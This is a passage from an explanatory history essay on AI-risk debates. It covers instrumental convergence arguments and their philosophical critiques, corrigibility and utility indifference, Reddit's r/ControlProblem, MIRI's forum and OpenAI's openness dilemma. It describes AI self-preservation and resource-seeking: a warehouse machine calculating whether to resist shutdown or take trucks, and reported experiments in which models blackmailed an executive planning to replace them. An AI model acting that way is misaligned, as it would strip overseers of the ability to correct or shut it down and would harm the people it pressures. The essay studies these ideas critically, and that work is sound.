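4. So it will probably try to survive and acquire resources.
5. Some of those resources belong to humans, who will have problems if it takes them.

Hawking credited the idea to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) had argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because they would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these instrumental goals drives, and wrote on his own page for the paper that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Hawking's "probably" is a looser version of the same qualification.

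The reply answers the biologist. A creature may compete for resources because it evolved to, or because resources would help it achieve a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats Stuart Russell's illustration that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot meant to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't value its own life.

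It is less clear how far the robot would go. Suppose a machine runs a warehouse, and its only goal is to send out one large order by Friday. It gets 100 points if the order goes out on time and none if it doesn't. It has a 95% chance of success with its own trucks, and a 97% chance if it also takes the neighbour's trucks without asking.

| What happens | Chance of success | Expected score if only the order matters | Expected score if taking the trucks costs 5 points |
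| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People switch the machine off | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| It uses its own trucks | 95% | 95 | 95 |
| It takes the neighbour's trucks too | 97% | 97 | 92 |

Survival is clearly useful here. The extra trucks are useful too, but they add only two points, so a machine that gives even slight weight to the neighbour's property will leave them alone. A machine whose only goal is the order might also leave them alone. If there is a 10% chance that people would switch it off for taking the trucks, taking them is worth only about 87 points. That chance would have to fall to about 2% before taking them became the better choice.

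A much more intelligent machine might get the risk that low, which is why the argument is about extremely intelligent machines. The goal also matters, because if the machine's goal were to send out as many boxes as possible forever, more trucks would nearly always help.

### Philosophers on instrumental goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers the most useful criticism of the argument. It separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful to an agent, that the agent would pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

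Hawking moves from the first claim to the second without much argument. He hardly addresses the third, since "problems for humans" could mean something much milder than extinction. His anthill example does suggest a catastrophe, but the engineer in it gives the ants no weight at all. To apply the example to AI, one has to show that people would build machines that gave humans too little weight, and that depends on how well people can design or train the machines.

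Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. It would be equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. In more complicated decisions, Gallow found that the machine would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. He gives the example of a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, which would waste time if it stopped to gather resources.

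Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that this result assumes total ignorance of what the AI wants. Developers do not pick goals at random. They may train a system to care about people or to make money, and more resources almost always help with making money. Gallow's result is therefore a good reason to reject the most general form of the argument, but it offers little reassurance about any particular machine.

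Other researchers have tried to prove that machines would seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so most such agents would avoid it. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states and stay in any one of them for ever. If rewards are assigned to these four states at random, the state with the highest reward is in the room three times out of four.

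In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room still has three, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland about 91% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either this is an easy way to make them harmless, or, if that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. This seems a strong objection to the inference from the theorem, though the theorem is still true.

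Recent AI models provide some evidence, although none of it settles the matter. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer about a plan may be a poor guide to what it does when acting on its own. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models working as email agents in an invented company sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave them few other options, so the experiments show that models can act to preserve themselves but don't show that they usually will.

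Today's language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, and could pick up a wish to survive by imitating them. This possibility complicates the biologist's point, and Hawking's contrast between designed and evolved minds doesn't account for it.

### Headlines about ants, capitalism and women

News outlets drew very different stories from the same answers. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* had a headline about AI wiping out humanity, but it reported his anthill analogy and his comments on timing and the intelligence explosion fairly fully. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* put inequality in the title and printed five of the AI answers. A Washington Post story, republished as The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, led with a joke Hawking had made about his assistant.

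HuffPost's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots* went further than Hawking's answer about jobs. He had not mentioned capitalism, and on the same day he had warned that a superintelligent AI could treat people like ants. When he died in March 2018, Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018) repeated the misreading. It presented the jobs answer as his last post on a public forum, under a headline stating that robots weren't the problem and capitalism was.

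WIRED's press release may have contributed to this. It shortened the questions and turned part of Hawking's answer about self-improvement into a question nobody had asked. It also left out his reply to the biologist, so a reporter who relied on it would have had the anthill analogy and the remarks on inequality, but no explanation of why a machine would want anything people have.

People who already worried about AI risk were delighted. One online commenter, who had donated to MIRI under its earlier name, was proud to see a gadget site cite Omohundro and said AI risk had finally gone mainstream. Much of the discussion that followed was an argument about whether a five-year-old's mother counts as a safe genie.

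### The end of the Science AMAs

Hara and colleagues invited 315 people who had hosted Science AMAs in 2016 and 2017 to complete a survey, and 70 did. About 95% of those called the experience positive and none called it negative, though the researchers suspected that unhappier hosts had not replied.

In the six threads that the study examined closely, readers often answered one another's questions as well as asking the scientists their own. Hawking's session was less typical of public engagement. It had about 30 times as many posts as the average thread in the study's period, which had 275, and a reader with a follow-up question for him had no real chance of a reply.

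Tracy reports in *How Reddit killed one of its most popular AMAs* that Nathan Allen, the head moderator, admitted deleting popular posts on r/science so that Science AMAs would rise to the top. Allen defended this by saying that Reddit's users like science when somebody shows it to them but do not look for it themselves. It is unclear whether he deleted posts for Hawking's AMA, but the practice means that the size of a Science AMA may not be a reliable measure of public interest.

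Reddit then stopped giving a fixed set of large subreddits a place on its front page, which made the deletions counterproductive. Allen said that removing the top two posts now hid the whole subreddit for three to five hours. Steve Huffman, the co-founder who had replaced Pao, called Allen's account of the changes misleading and promised new features to promote events. Allen was not persuaded and ended the series in May 2018.

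In *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything*, McCloskey (2018) regretted losing a place where researchers could reach a large audience without first building a following. Later sessions moved to r/IAmA, where the revolt over Taylor's dismissal had started. Scientists there no longer had the r/science moderators to keep trolls away.

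## August to December 2015: r/ControlProblem and the announcement of OpenAI

A Reddit user created r/ControlProblem on 29 August 2015, while Hawking was still writing his answers. Timelines Wiki gives its full title as "The Artificial General Intelligence Control Problem". *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) gives the same date in a list of 39 subreddits about AI and technology. Nobody outside Reddit seems to have recorded who created the subreddit, who it was for, or what its first rules were.

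Reddit users already had places to discuss AI. According to the same list, r/singularity and r/AGI date from 2008, and r/Futurology, where Muehlhauser held his AMA, dates from 2011. None of the older subreddits on the list dealt only with controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers.

There was other news about AI risk in August. FLI had announced in July which researchers would share Musk's $10 million, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy now added $1.2 million. Musk, Bostrom and Russell sat on a panel about AI risk at EA Global, a conference for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

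### MIRI's forum for technical work

Five months earlier, MIRI had opened a forum on the same problem for a much smaller audience. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the forum's public launch on 18 March, after several months of private use. Timelines Wiki dates the launch to 4 November 2014, which is probably when the private version opened.

According to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, the early users came from LessWrong and a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. MIRI wanted them to work on problems they could state mathematically. One was how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Another was corrigibility, or how to build a machine that lets people correct it.

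Corrigibility is hard because a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Benja Fallenstein, who helped build the forum, wrote there about a possible remedy called utility indifference. Suppose a warehouse machine expects to score 95 points if people leave it running. If its designers arranged for it to score 95 points when switched off too, it would have no reason to resist. But it would also have no reason to maintain the off switch, and would not give up even one point to repair it. Anyone can check this example with arithmetic, but a general argument about whether a superintelligence would let people switch it off is harder to check that way.

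The moderators reserved the right to close unsuitable discussions, such as those about general futurism, "non-technical philosophizing" or existential risks, unless they applied directly to the research. MIRI had built the forum because of an existential risk, but this policy excluded most discussion of the subject. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, a LessWrong thread about the launch, one reason was that academics sent to LessWrong by MIRI's supporters had wondered why a site about decision theory also had discussions of polyamory and Harry Potter.

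An early version of the rules also discouraged discussion of AI and machine learning, and one commenter in the thread called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". The organisers narrowed the rule to "general advances" in those fields. The commenter also complained that there was nowhere to discuss practical AI safety, and said that software at Google and Facebook was probably recommending whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The commenter argued that learning to build a recommendation system that respected its makers' values would help people immediately and might teach researchers something about the larger problem.

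The commenter objected mainly to studying imaginary machines with unlimited computing power. Nobody has such a machine, and the commenter expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years, probably before MIRI's theory was ready to use. Someone who worked for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, so researchers should try to solve that version first. They also pointed out that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. Other commenters answered that Charles Babbage had designed such a computer a century before Turing, and that Konrad Zuse later built a working one for practical purposes.

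Another participant put the median date for human-level AI close to 2070. In 2026, the critic's range of 2025 to 2030 looks much better. The critic was less accurate about design, expecting a hodgepodge of special-purpose techniques, but general-purpose language models now lead the field. The MIRI researcher had at least said that half-finished solutions might be worth having within 15 years "just in case", but admitted not knowing a good way to make them.

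There is no sign that this complaint led anyone to create r/ControlProblem, but the subreddit gave people somewhere to post what MIRI's moderators rejected.

### What an open subreddit added

*Effective Altruism subreddit*, a notice about r/EffectiveAltruism, recommended that subreddit for small questions and informal ideas, and because Reddit let people remain anonymous. The same features would have helped beginners on r/ControlProblem, who could ask why people couldn't just unplug the machine without having to learn decision theory before they asked.

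The drawback is that a beginner's vote counts as much as a researcher's, and Reddit shows only a single total. The AI Alignment Forum, a later technical site, addressed this by keeping two scores. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explained that members could promote posts and comments to it from LessWrong, where readers would see one score from both sites combined and another from the forum's members alone. If a post had 100 points overall but only three from members, readers could tell that other users liked it more than the specialists did.

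According to *Welcome and FAQ*, only about 50 to 100 specialists could post on the Alignment Forum without review, and the organisers did not expect that number to grow quickly. Outsiders could gain access by writing on LessWrong until members noticed them. That was a slow way to get a simple question answered, so an open subreddit remained useful for people who did not plan to become researchers.

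### r/ControlProblem after ChatGPT

r/ControlProblem stayed small even after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected 3,434 posts from it between then and the end of June 2025, or fewer than four a day. Over the same period they collected 73,004 from r/OpenAI and 402,353 from r/ChatGPT. These figures count posts, so they do not show how many people read the subreddit, and strict moderators can keep the number down.

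The researchers then kept only posts that mentioned generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, and removed deleted posts and posts without text. This left 203 of r/ControlProblem's posts, about 6%, compared with 25% of r/OpenAI's. The filter probably removed many posts that were just a headline and a link, because only 13 of 128,322 posts remained from r/technology, where people mostly share links to news stories. The low percentage for r/ControlProblem therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people there ignored the AI systems of the day.

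For the University of Tartu master's thesis *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa interviewed five people in early 2025. Three of them had answered an invitation on r/ControlProblem. The first built AI systems for companies in South America, the second was a software developer in northern Europe, and the third, in western Europe, had only a personal interest. The first expected superintelligence in about ten years, and the second in 15 to 20. When asked whether AI would share human goals, the first said "fifty-fifty" and admitted having no evidence either way.

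All three thought that existing safety measures were inadequate, but the western European also argued that holding back a technology that could make everyone richer does "monumental amounts of harm". Three volunteers are too few to represent the subreddit, and people who agree to an hour's interview about AI safety are probably more interested in the subject than most members.

No study seems to have measured the quality of discussion on r/ControlProblem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something related in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, using a language model to find toxic posts in 25 AI subreddits. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They labelled 30.0% of posts as toxic in subreddits that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, and 4.4% in four general ones. r/ControlProblem was among the 39 subreddits they considered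 from Pessianzadeh and colleagues' work, but they kept only the four busiest that qualified as general.

The 30% figure cannot be applied to people who fear superintelligence, because most of the subreddits behind it, such as r/ArtistHate and r/aislop, are about other complaints. r/AIDangers, the closest in subject to r/ControlProblem, supplied about 2% of the labelled posts in that group. The practical campaigns that Zhang and colleagues found on these subreddits also had little to do with superintelligence. More than half of the actions targeted the collection of training data, mainly through "image cloaking", in which artists alter their pictures slightly to make them less useful to an AI model.

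*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, a survey of posts from across Reddit, found similar variety. It used 40 search terms to collect posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026 and sorted 6,374 of them into 23 topics. The largest topic held about a tenth of the posts. The most negative posts were about job losses, AI-generated spam, AI misuse in schools and broken trust in particular AI companies.

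The author concluded that Reddit's users cared more about immediate problems than about extinction. That may be true, but the evidence is fairly weak. One of the search terms was "AI replace jobs", which would have brought in anxious posts about work. Also, a program that scores emotional tone does not measure how important a subject is to the writer. Someone who has just lost a job to a chatbot will probably sound angrier than someone who calmly argues that AI could kill everyone.

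### OpenAI and the argument about openness

OpenAI's founders worried about superintelligence too, but they planned to build advanced AI themselves. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June he told a conference that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. He and Musk became OpenAI's co-chairs and first donors, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*.

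OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would share its research and try to make AI benefit humanity as a whole. Pessianzadeh and colleagues list r/OpenAI as created the same day. Because one person can create a subreddit, the date is not evidence that Reddit's users welcomed the news.

The promise to share research raised the question of whether the makers of advanced AI should tell everyone how to build it if it might be dangerous. The January open letter had not addressed this question.

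The main argument for publishing AI methods is that it keeps any one group from dominating. If a single company or government has the only advanced AI, everyone else has to hope that it behaves well. Publishing lets others build the same thing and lets outsiders look for mistakes. The main argument against publishing is that each additional team with the methods might carelessly cause an accident, and the most careless team may determine what happens to everyone.

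Both arguments can be correct, and which matters more depends on the probabilities. Suppose a team with a monopoly on advanced AI has a 15% chance of abusing its power, and sharing the methods among 20 teams eliminates this danger. Suppose also that each team has some chance of causing an accident that would be disastrous for everyone.

| Chance of an accident for each team | Total risk if one team keeps the methods secret | Total risk if 20 teams have them |
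| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2% | 17% | 33% |

Sharing is safer if the teams are very careful and much more dangerous if they are only fairly careful. The two policies are equally risky when each team has about a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster. Nobody in 2015 could have estimated that chance to within a factor of ten, so people who agreed on every step of the argument could still disagree about whether to publish.

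The example assumes that nobody can stop an accident once it starts. If the other teams could use their own AI to contain half of the accidents, the risk from sharing in the second row would fall from 33% to 18%, about the same as the risk from secrecy. Whether they could depends largely on how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen. In Bostrom's fastest scenario, as Jõemaa describes it, a machine becomes superintelligent within minutes or days, leaving the other teams no time to react. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 essay that slower progress was more likely, according to Timelines Wiki. If he is right, sharing is less dangerous than the example suggests.

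Competition complicates both arguments. One of the people Jõemaa recruited from r/ControlProblem described AI development as an arms race in which there is "very little in it for anyone who gets AI second". Sharing everything might make such a race less intense, because the team in second place would get the technology anyway. But it might also help slower teams catch up, which would leave the leader less time for safety work.

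Publication is also irreversible, whereas a laboratory that keeps a method secret can still publish it later. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the laboratory is being careful, and a company can use safety as an excuse for keeping a commercial advantage.

Organisations that worried about AI risk became less open within a few years. In late 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, even though it had built a public forum in 2015 partly so that newcomers could find and join its work. In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but at first held back the full version. That decision started a wider debate about what AI laboratories should publish.

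OpenAI did not lose the support of people who had funded safety research because of the decision, at least at first, since much of their money had already arrived. Open Philanthropy had given the laboratory $30 million in March 2017, eight times the $3.75 million it awarded MIRI that October. Several OpenAI employees left in late 2020 or early 2021 and started Anthropic, a rival AI company. Christiano left around the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center. In late 2023 an attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI failed. Some people considered this a defeat for AI safety, because he wanted to move fast.
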